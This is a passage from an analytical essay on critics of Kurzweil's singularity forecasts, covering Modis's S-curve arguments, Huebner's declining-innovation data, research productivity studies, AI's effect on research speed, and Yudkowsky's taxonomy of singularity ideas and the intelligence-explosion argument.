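The chart is weak evidence even of past acceleration, since a compiler's habits would produce the same diagonal whether or not change had accelerated. For human history, population is better evidence, because counting people doesn't require judging which events are milestones. Population grew faster and faster for thousands of years. The blogger behind the "special present" analysis had suggested earlier that population growth alone might explain the growing number of breakthroughs in the last two thousand years,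 if each billion people produce about two per century. In that case, inventions came faster because there were more inventors, and the acceleration need not continue now that population growth is slowing.

The case for acceleration before there were people depends much more on the choice of milestones. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, still accepts an accelerating pattern on Earth but finds that the development of the universe slowed down for its first few billion years. When the specialists listed the main events in the history of life without trying to lead up to the computer, their lists included long stretches in which those events came at a steady pace.

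## Theodore Modis and the argument that growth levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded the forecasting consultancy Growth Dynamics, compiled Kurzweil's milestones and thought they pointed to a slowdown. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls that the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review *The Singularity Is Near*. His review, "The Singularity Myth", accused Kurzweil and other singularitarians of "para-science", by which he meant work that neglects natural laws, precise definitions, careful data checks and error estimates. He also admitted that he stopped reading the 650-page book around page 150, and that the BBC's science programme *Horizon* had found his own papers on the subject "too speculative".

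### The logistic curve

Modis's main claim is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. He thinks growth that looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve, which also describes rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics, rumours and the sales of a new product. In each case the rate of growth is proportional both to the amount X that already exists and to the room left below a ceiling M:

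dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), so X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here α sets the steepness, and t₀ is the midpoint, when X is half of M. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the exponential term, so X ≈ Me^(α(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. The quantities in this table all start at 1 and double every period at first, but they have different ceilings.

| Period | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
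|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 891 | 8,125 | 8,192 |

Someone whose measurements are accurate to 5 percent could not tell the three apart during the first five periods. Even after thirteen, they could not tell a ceiling of a million from no ceiling. When a quantity has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is 11 percent when the quantity is at 10 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent when it is at 13 percent, and 100 percent when it is halfway. Modis thinks most people would notice the gap once it reaches about 15 percent.

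So early data can neither rule out a ceiling nor locate one. For example, in Modis's own chapter, his S-curve for world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion. When he fits the same kind of curve to the population since the time of Christ, it levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700, give or take 75 percent. He suggests that both could be right if further S-curves follow the present one.

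### Goodness of fit

Kurzweil printed an R² beside each of his exponential trends to show how well it fit the data. Modis objected that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, though neither describes the other well. His example doesn't apply to a trend line fitted in the usual way, because the fitting procedure chooses the slope that best matches the data.

A better example would have made his point. If a quantity's yearly growth rate falls steadily to half its starting value, the quantity follows a curve on a logarithmic graph, yet a straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.99. A high R² therefore doesn't rule out slowing growth.

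Modis believed he had found such a case in Kurzweil's graph of the US economy. He compared the fits of an S-curve and an exponential by chi-square, which adds up the squared errors after scaling them by the uncertainty in the data, so a lower score means a better fit. The S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. He concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. This was a poor forecast, as the economy grew faster in the ten years after 2013 than in the ten years before, which included the financial crisis.

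Modis also argued that Kurzweil's double exponential comes from dividing one S-curve, the performance of processors, by another, their price. Falling prices can make this ratio grow faster. If performance grows by 30 percent a year while prices first hold steady and later fall by 20 percent a year, performance per dollar grows by 30 percent a year at first and by about 62 percent later. The growth rate rises only once, so the extra acceleration would be temporary.

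### The knee of the curve

An exponential curve has no "knee", the stage at which growth starts to look explosive, though Kurzweil often refers to one and puts the present close to it. Modis showed that the knee's apparent position depends on the vertical scale. He redrew one curve at four scales, much as Philip Winston had, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

He then tried to give the word a usable meaning, as the level at which most observers would call the growth explosive. If every exponential turns into an S-curve, one can take S-curves whose ceilings are known or widely agreed and see how far below the ceiling the knee was. His review used these cases:

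| Growth process | Where Modis put the knee | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1950, at 2.5 billion | 28% |
| World population, by another reading | Mid-17th century, at 700 million | 8% |
| Total US oil production | Early 20th century | 10% |
| Transistors on an Intel processor | About 2005 | 3% |

The last figure comes from Gordon Moore, who expected five more generations of chips. Five doublings make a factor of 32, so the chips of the day had reached about 3 percent of their ceiling. Modis concluded that a process at its knee can grow at most about thirtyfold, and he allowed for a hundredfold to be safe.

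He applied this to supercomputers. Kurzweil's graph, extended to 2045, gives 6 × 10²³ operations per second. Modis treated 2045 as the knee and put the final ceiling below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more. Modis's arithmetic is slightly off, since a hundredfold increase would give 6 × 10²⁵ and even a thirtyfold increase would give 2 × 10²⁵. In 2012 he added that people would stop wanting more computing power, just as they no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators.

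The estimate depends on where Modis chose to put each knee, and he later moved some of them. The 2012 chapter puts the knee for oil in the early 1930s, drops the 1950 date for population, and allows three more generations of chips instead of five. The knees then lie between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves at most fourteenfold growth. *There Will Be No Singularity*, a shorter statement of the argument, gives a range of sevenfold to tenfold. Modis's upper limit for the knee is the point where the S-curve visibly leaves the exponential. For the lower limit, he compares a young growth process to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat when it is below a tenth of its final height. He thinks a process at that stage can't seriously affect society.

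The seedling is a poor comparison for computers. How much a technology affects people depends on what it can already do, not on its eventual limit. Computers had transformed most offices by 2005, when the largest processors had less than 1 percent as many transistors as the largest in 2023.

Supercomputer speeds also provide a direct test. Kurzweil put the knee near the time of his book, and Modis accepted that date for transistors. In November 2005 the fastest supercomputer performed 281 trillion operations per second. By 2013 the record was 120 times higher, and by late 2024 it was about 6,200 times higher. Either 2005 was not the knee, or a hundredfold was too low an estimate of the growth that would follow it.

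Even a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations per second would allow a singularity. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁶, so a single machine at Modis's ceiling would match a billion brains. In a short comment printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Vernor Vinge wrote that the critical question is what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. The shape of the curve beyond that level matters much less.

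### One large S-curve or a chain of small ones

In a longer reply in the same volume, Kurzweil complained that Modis had borrowed the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book and used it against a claim Kurzweil had never made. He repeated that his law is about price-performance, which keeps growing as one paradigm replaces another. In an essay on Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors then replaced them. He thinks the pressure to find a successor grows as the limits of the current method become apparent.

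On this basis Kurzweil dismissed most of Modis's examples. Modis had argued, for instance, that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it, and cited deaths in American car accidents, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years. Kurzweil answered that car accidents, AIDS, population and nuclear power are not information technologies. He added that the number of Internet users must stop growing when everyone is online, and that transistors per chip belong to a single paradigm. He calculated that physics still allows computing to improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it has improved since it began.

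Kurzweil also pointed to algorithms as a separate source of growth. He quoted a report to the US president about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is one problem from one field, but it shows that progress in computing can continue after chips stop improving.

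Modis accepts that S-curves can follow one another, with slow periods in between, but he argues that they fit inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Kurzweil called this "not relevant" without explaining why. It is relevant, because a series of S-curves can add up to either exponential growth or a larger S-curve, and four past transitions between computing technologies don't show which one is forming.

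Modis proposed estimating how close a technology is to its limit from how quickly its products replace each other. In his model, the small curves last longest around the midpoint of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. If products begin to replace each other three times as fast as before, the technology behind them is about 87 percent exhausted. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest and its successor, Vista, only 57 percent as long, so he took XP as the midpoint and expected growth to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it, longer than XP's five and a quarter, so XP was not the midpoint. A company's release schedule may also be a poor guide to technical limits.

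The logistic formula allows a stricter test. It requires the percentage growth rate to fall in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, so when the rate has halved, the quantity is at half its ceiling and can only double once more. In Coyle and Hampton's data for ordinary processors doing many jobs at once, computing per dollar doubled every 1.2 years from 2000 to 2005 and every 2.8 years in the following decade. On a single logistic curve, computing per dollar would have passed 57 percent of its ceiling by 2015 and could then have grown less than 1.8-fold. By 2022 it had more than doubled from its 2015 level, and on graphics processors it had nearly quadrupled.

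Computing since 2000 therefore fits neither Kurzweil's curve nor Modis's. Its growth has slowed, which is inconsistent with Kurzweil's formula, but has lasted longer than it would on a single logistic curve. Successive methods still seem to form a chain, with recent ones delivering less growth per year than earlier ones.

Predicting where such a chain ends requires knowing what runs out. There are only so many stable elements to discover and so many Italian towns to connect. Computing is far from the limits of physics, but money and electricity could run short much sooner. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* suggests that Modis's long-term curve could be limited by how fast people can learn and how fast they can extract energy. Modis himself mostly infers the ceiling from the shape of the curve, which early data cannot reveal.

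### Modis's forecasts against events

Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise by less than a factor of 32 after 2005. Intel's largest processor at that time, an Itanium 2, had 592 million, so his limit was about 19 billion. Apple's M1 Max passed it in 2021 with 57 billion, and the M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, though these chips also include a graphics processor. The M3 Max has 155 times as many transistors as the Itanium 2 had nineteen years earlier. Doubling every two years would have produced about a 720-fold increase, so growth did slow, but far less than Modis expected. His 2012 forecast, of less than an eightfold increase from that year's chips, was also too low. Intel's Poulson, which he cited as evidence for the S-curve, had 3.1 billion transistors, and the M3 Max has about thirty times as many.

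Modis did better on population. The world had a little over 8 billion people in 2024, and growth has slowed much as it would on an S-curve. His ceiling of 9 billion is probably too low, because the United Nations' 2024 projections pass that number in the late 2030s and peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. His best forecast was for AIDS deaths in the United States. A curve he fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the actual share followed it until the mid-1990s, when better treatment brought it down.

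Internet use, however, rose past the levels at which Modis expected it to pause. He thought the number of users had stopped growing for the time being in the United States, at 72 percent of Americans, and would reach a temporary ceiling of 33 percent of people outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024, more than 90 percent of Americans and about two thirds of all people were online.

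### The next milestone

Modis's most ambitious forecast was about history as a whole. In his 2002 paper, he defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones on his list are equally important, the change each one brought is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He plotted these values against each milestone's position in the sequence rather than against time, and fitted both an exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic.

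Modis reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the bell curve and 30 percent for the exponential. These figures measure how often random error alone would produce a fit at least as bad, not the chance that each curve is right. Both curves are acceptable by this measure. Modis later wrote that "there are too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

The two curves gave very different dates for the next milestone. The bell-shaped curve peaked around 1990 and put it in 2033, 38 years after the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995. (The 2002 paper gives 2038 because it counts from 2000.) The exponential curve required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Modis later reported that these were missing, and he took their absence as confirmation that there was no need for a singularity.

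The absence of these three milestones also counts against Modis's own argument from the knee, which requires them just as the exponential does. In "The Singularity Myth" he had used the knee to estimate that milestones would keep coming faster until about 2020, when they would be half a year apart, and then slow down.

In his later papers Modis looked for a physical reason to expect a decline. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, argues that the complexity of the world will rise and then fall, as it does when cream mixes into coffee. The swirls that form during mixing are harder to describe than the separate layers or the final mixture. But the coffee cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself classes the evolution of the world as an open system. The comparison also doesn't show when the peak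 will come.

Modis (2026) has since suggested a more mundane cause, slowing population growth, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He observes that the yearly increase in world population peaked about 25 years before his complexity curve did, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. This gives some reason to expect a slowdown as long as new ideas come from people, but if machines take over much of the research, the number of researchers will no longer depend on births.

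### Who decides what counts as a milestone

Modis's forecast for 2033 gave a date but no definite event, so any of several developments could have confirmed it. He suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps together with a human mission to Mars. He also mentioned that Paul Boyer, who had supplied one of his lists, predicted that the next milestone would be human devastation of species and the environment.

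In 2025 Modis added AI to the list as the next milestone and dated it to 2023. The S-curve had forecast the milestone for ten years later and the exponential for fifteen years earlier, so the S-curve came closer. But the gap since the Internet is then 28 years, while the one before it was about 45, so change was still accelerating on Modis's own measure. When he fitted the curve again with AI included, the peak moved from around 1990 to around 2015. Kelly had complained that the singularity always seems near, and Modis's peak has similarly stayed close to the present.

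His new data did little to make the choice of events more objective. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the contributions he lists come from two of them and two other scientists, who saw his list and suggested one or two additions each. He got another 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He calls an event "major" if it appears at least twice in the combined data, but the lists are not independent enough for a second appearance to be good evidence of its importance.

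In 2012 Modis himself asked whether the apparent acceleration might simply reflect what people remember. Someone had told him to include Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people would remember either one in a thousand years. He later answered that the most important milestones would probably be remembered.

A fair test would need a written rule, fixed in advance, for choosing and dating events, and judges who don't know the forecast dates. Even then the result would take years, because by Modis's definition nobody can measure how much change a milestone brought until the next one comes. For AI, he expects the next one around 2050, some five years after Kurzweil's singularity.

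## Jonathan Huebner and the claim that innovation is slowing

Modis thought the world was near its peak rate of change. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the Naval Air Warfare Center in California, argued that the peak had come in 1873. He had noticed that promised advances kept arriving late, and wondered whether technology has a limit. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, looked for such a limit in the historical record. The paper appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal that had asked Modis to review Kurzweil.

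### Innovations per billion people

Huebner had an economic limit in mind. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would never be worth the money. He expected people to run out of inventions worth making long before they reached the limits of physics.

His data came from *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. Huebner used the 7,198 since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. If technology had no limit, he reasoned, each person would have more and more existing technology to build on, so the rate per person should rise exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should rise, peak about halfway there and then fall, in a bell curve. He fitted this formula to the years from 1453 to 2003:

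r = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂ × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. The best fit has k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078 and k₃ = 0.00001732. With a constant population, the formula would give an ordinary bell curve peaking in 1832. Population growth makes the bell higher and narrower, and moves the peak to 1873. The table shows the rate given by the formula and the number of events per year, which is the rate multiplied by the population.

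| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 7.9 | 3 | 23 |

The rate of innovation per person fell throughout the twentieth century, but the number of innovations kept rising until about 1980. Huebner himself says that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. In *Entering a dark age of innovation*, published in New Scientist, Adler (2005) reports Huebner's estimate that the current rate of seven events per billion people a year was the same as in 1600. But at that rate, the 550 million people alive in 1600 would have produced about four innovations a year, and the population of the 1990s about forty. The title's "dark age" comes from Huebner's forecast that the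 rate would fall to its medieval level in 2024, though he told Adler he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages.

Dividing by population measures how much the average person contributes, which helps in judging whether inventing is getting harder. It is a poor measure of how fast the world changes, because everybody can use an invention that one person makes. Someone living in 1980 had to get used to twice as many new developments a year as someone living in 1873, regardless of population.

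Kurzweil's claim is about the pace of change, so it should be compared with the last column, which doesn't support it either. He puts the doubling time for progress at ten years now and longer in the past, but the number of events on this list took a century to double once and then began to fall.

Huebner also considered dividing by world income per head, which grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century while population grew 3.8-fold. The decline would then be about two and a half times steeper, so he called his own figure conservative. But any denominator that grows faster makes the decline steeper. Incomes also grew largely because of earlier inventions, so dividing by income would make innovation look weaker the more it had raised incomes.

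### Eighty-five percent of the limit

To find the limit, Huebner added up all the events the formula predicts, past and future. By 2004 the world had reached 85 percent of the total, and he expected it to reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. If 7,198 events are 85 percent, about 1,300 remain for the rest of history. He compared technology to a tree and said that people had already found the trunk and main branches and were now filling in the twigs and leaves.

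The limit follows from Huebner's choice of a bell curve, since the area under a bell curve is always finite and fitting one to any set of dates will produce a ceiling. He did compare it with an exponential that grows by 0.7 percent a year, fitted to the cumulative total up to 1873. Extended to 2004, the exponential reaches 90 on a scale where the bell curve reaches 85. After five and a half centuries the two totals differ by only 6 percent, and most of the divergence lies in the future.

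The curves are easier to tell apart by their yearly counts. The exponential gives about 53 events in 2004 and the bell curve gives 34. But the number of events per year starts falling only around 1980, and the editors had the least time to judge those last two decades.

Much of the world's population growth had taken place in poor countries, where few people had the chance to invent anything, so Huebner also divided the number of patents granted to American residents by the American population. That rate peaked in 1916, fell by about half and rose again in the 1990s. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, looked up newer figures and found patents per head back at 95 percent of their peak.

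The rise continued, and in 2019 American residents received about 167,000 patents, or some 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the old peak. The patent curve that Huebner offered as additional evidence of a limit no longer looks like a bell. More patents don't necessarily mean more invention, since companies also file them to protect themselves in court, but that objection applies equally to the patents of 1916.

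### An arbitrary list

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events" with no basis as a measure of innovation. Critics made the same objection to Kurzweil's milestone chart, so he can't consistently apply it only to Huebner's list. If historians' lists are good enough to show that change accelerated over billions of years, a much longer list should be good enough to show what happened in the last five hundred years. Huebner's source also had the advantage that its editors weren't trying to prove anything about acceleration.

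Huebner argued that a subjective list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standard throughout. By his own account they didn't, since the book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which repeated what the first had shown. He argued, correctly, that removing such entries would make the recent decline steeper. But if the editors were generous with shuttle flights, they may have been strict about software or genetics, and the totals don't show whether they were.

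Smart accepted the decline as a fact about what historians notice, but denied that innovation itself was slowing. He thought more and more of it took place "under the hood", in computations that nobody records as inventions. A modern car, for example, contains much automated design and planning. Bailey adds that a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both automobiles but contain very different technologies. Huebner answered that if something isn't noticeable to the people who chronicle technology, it is probably minor.

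Neither Smart nor Huebner offered a way to settle this. Anyone can defend a theory of acceleration by appealing to invisible progress unless somebody measures its effects, while Huebner's answer makes the chroniclers right by definition. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005) quotes another explanation from Smart's review. As people grow richer and technology meets more of their needs, they may care less about new technology and more about personal growth. The slowdown in human invention would then be real, but caused by a lack of interest rather than a lack of possibilities.

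Eric Drexler, whom Lanier had named alongside Kurzweil, proposed a better method: tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. He observed that only some of these had grown exponentially. Progress since 2005 has been just as mixed. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from millions of dollars to under a thousand, while airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Neither a general law of acceleration nor a general decline predicts this mixture. Drexler also expected nanotechnology to overcome Huebner's limit by letting people manufacture goods atom by atom on a desktop, which nobody can do yet.

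Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the number of innovations per person could fall even if every inventor was as productive as before. Modis's claim is plausible if it refers to everyone with the education and freedom to invent, since populations grew fastest where the fewest people had either. It is not true of professional researchers, whose numbers grew much faster than the population.

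### A grandmother's lifetime

Three years later, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, reached a similar conclusion without counting anything. *Singular Simplicity* (2008) argues that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more technological progress than he had. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the spread of information technology and the birth-control pill, though he had also watched men walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

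Readers replied with their own lists. One agreed with Nordmann until he listed everything since about 1957 that had changed people's lives, including pacemakers, MRI scanners, satellite navigation and the Web. Another pointed out that the article's illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

Nordmann's better evidence is that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's lifetime, which can be measured without ranking inventions. But it fell by nearly the same percentage again afterwards. In the United States, about 30 children in every thousand died before the age of five in 1960, and between six and seven in 2019. An 80 percent fall that ends at 30 must have begun at 150, so the earlier fall saved about 120 children in every thousand and the later one about 24.

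Medicine kept improving at the same proportional rate, but measured in lives saved per thousand births, its progress slowed to a fifth of its earlier pace. Nordmann cares about what "mattered greatly in human terms", so the second measure is the right one here. Exponential progress can therefore continue while each further step matters less to people. Nordmann was too gloomy about older patients, though. He wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but the American age-adjusted death rate from stroke had fallen by about three quarters since 1960.

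Nordmann also attacked extrapolation in fields far from computer chips. People had sent 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. He thought they had ignored how hard a person must concentrate to send each bit. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, about 40 percent of the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but researchers decoded the movements of attempted speech and so got around the obstacle Nordmann described.

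### More researchers for the same progress

Huebner divided by everyone alive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues divided by the people who do research, in a paper called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which circulated from 2017 and appeared in 2020. They treated growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology improves by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers working on it rises, research productivity must be falling. The best-known case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is Moore's law. The paper estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress*, an article by a finance professor, notes that the paper found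 the same pattern in farming and medicine.

Kurzweil's claim is about percentage growth. For exponential growth to continue by itself, the same effort must keep producing the same percentage gain, and in chips it didn't. The number of transistors added per researcher did rise sharply, but only because later doublings started from a larger base: going from one billion transistors to two billion adds far more than going from 2,000 to 4,000, though the percentage gain is the same.

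This evidence bears on the mathematical model in Kurzweil's appendix, in which more spending on computers makes growth accelerate. Webster (2017) explains in a commentary on the working paper that one would expect more researchers to speed up productivity growth, because a good idea can spread through the whole economy. In the chip industry, however, an 18-fold increase in researchers only kept growth roughly steady, because discoveries became harder to make about as fast as companies added researchers.

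Most later work also suggests that innovation is slowing. One chapter title in the OECD's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* mentions "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* describes a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, which reported a drop in innovation of at least 90 percent since the Second World War. That study counts a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that much of the drop came from papers whose own references were missing from the database, which made older papers look more original than they were.

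The RMIT article adds an analysis of more than 11 million American patents from 1969 to 2024, sorted by how new their language and ideas were. The total number of patents grew exponentially, but the number of radical inventions has been flat since the early 2000s. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2005 and by 1.4 percent from 2005 to 2025, which lengthened its doubling time from 33 years to 50.

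By the same analysis, radical innovation in machine learning peaked between 2015 and 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. Yet AI systems improved more after 2019 than ever before, largely because developers enlarged and refined existing methods. A measure based on new patents missed the most important technical advance of the period, which supports Drexler's advice to measure what a technology can do.

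If ideas get harder to find, continued progress requires a growing number of people looking for them. Cold Takes' *why it matters if ideas get harder to find* suggests that better education and fewer barriers for women and people in poor countries could provide this growth for a while, but only until everyone has a decent chance to innovate. The Center for Global Development sees no reason to panic, but it expects fewer potential innovators in future and thinks growth in living standards will eventually slow; both forecasts assume that people do the innovating.

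### Whether AI has reversed the decline

Huebner thought the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and he listed AI among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again. The decline could then reverse even if ideas became no easier to find, because an enormous number of machines would also be searching for them.

This has begun in mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In software, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's research is sped up by coding agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. In October the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded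 in 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed in 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs a finished model.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but a task is a small part of a research project. Suppose agents did 46 percent of the work instantly. People would still need as long as before for the other 54 percent, so the project would go less than twice as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if machines do all the inventing, but stays steady if people must still do a sufficiently important part. Kurzweil's sixth step, in which human thinking no longer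 holds up progress, therefore requires nearly complete automation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) doubt that even very capable AI would remove the remaining delays quickly. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they think people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The agents may soon do better, given how fast they have improved at other work.

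Their argument about institutions would still hold if the agents wrote excellent papers. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the Internet, and argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Their example in 2026 is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If a drug needs four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval, instant discovery would shorten the wait only from twelve years to eight.

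Even if drug trials remain as slow as they are now, AI could increase the number of new drugs by choosing better candidates to test. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. If only half failed, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether simulated tests and better regulation could shorten the delays, and they criticise people who treat slow trials as the end of the discussion.

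So far, the evidence doesn't show a reversal beyond mathematics and software. In both fields a computer can check much of the work within minutes, so an AI system can try many approaches and keep what succeeds. New crops have to be grown and new drugs have to be tested in patients, which takes much longer. No measurements yet show that either is arriving faster for the same effort, but this early, that is only weak evidence against a reversal. Drug trials and approval take about eight years, so even a great acceleration in laboratory research in 2026 would not increase the number of approved drugs until the 2030s.

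## Critics who shared the expectation of superhuman AI

Modis and Huebner expected progress to level off, but other critics thought machines would overtake people whether or not technology followed Kurzweil's curves. The most influential is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. He is much less optimistic than Kurzweil, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

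### Three schools under one name

Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas about the Singularity in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found. He complained that people kept mashing them into "Singularity paste". For each idea he gave a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from the past | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps the futurist Alvin Toffler |
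| Event horizon | Technology will soon produce minds smarter than people, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | This feedback runs away and quickly produces minds far beyond the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

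The three core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law. If machines smarter than people arrive before then, the forecaster is predicting what they will do, which is impossible according to the event horizon view. The forecast also assumes that these machines will improve technology at the pace people did, whereas Yudkowsky expects them to go much faster. His own school conflicts with the event horizon view too, since expecting the machines to improve rapidly until they hit physical limits is a prediction about the supposedly unpredictable period.

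In practice the schools overlap. Kurzweil told Kelly that "singularity" refers to an event horizon, yet *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter on life in 2099. Vinge, the only advocate listed for the event-horizon school, based his predicted dates on the steady improvement of hardware, as the accelerating-change school does.

The strong claim about the event horizon also goes too far, because people can sometimes foresee what a smarter mind will achieve without knowing how it will do it. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, saying that a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But even a poor player could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat them.

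### An argument without a trend line

Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in a machine's intelligence leads to k further improvements of similar size. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, so the total never exceeds 10. If k is 0.99, the total never exceeds 100. If k is 1.01, the total grows without limit, and the thousandth round alone produces roughly 21,000 improvements.

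The argument therefore depends on whether k is above or below 1. The history of computing doesn't show which, because the engineers who built faster computers over a century did not become smarter with each improvement. Good's argument would have been equally sound if computers had improved slowly or irregularly, as long as someone eventually built one that could design a better one. He published it in 1965, the same year as Moore's first article about chips, so he had no long trend to extrapolate.

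The argument also gives a reason to distrust the trend. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that one day the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half, and the endless series would fit into three years. Physical limits would stop it somewhere, but the 18-month trend would already have failed soon after the researchers became programs, even if it had fit all the earlier data perfectly.

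That example assumes that only thinking takes time, but factories and experiments would not speed up with the researchers' thoughts. Sustaining Moore's law has also taken a growing number of researchers, which suggests that each improvement makes the next one harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this an open problem. He frames it as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

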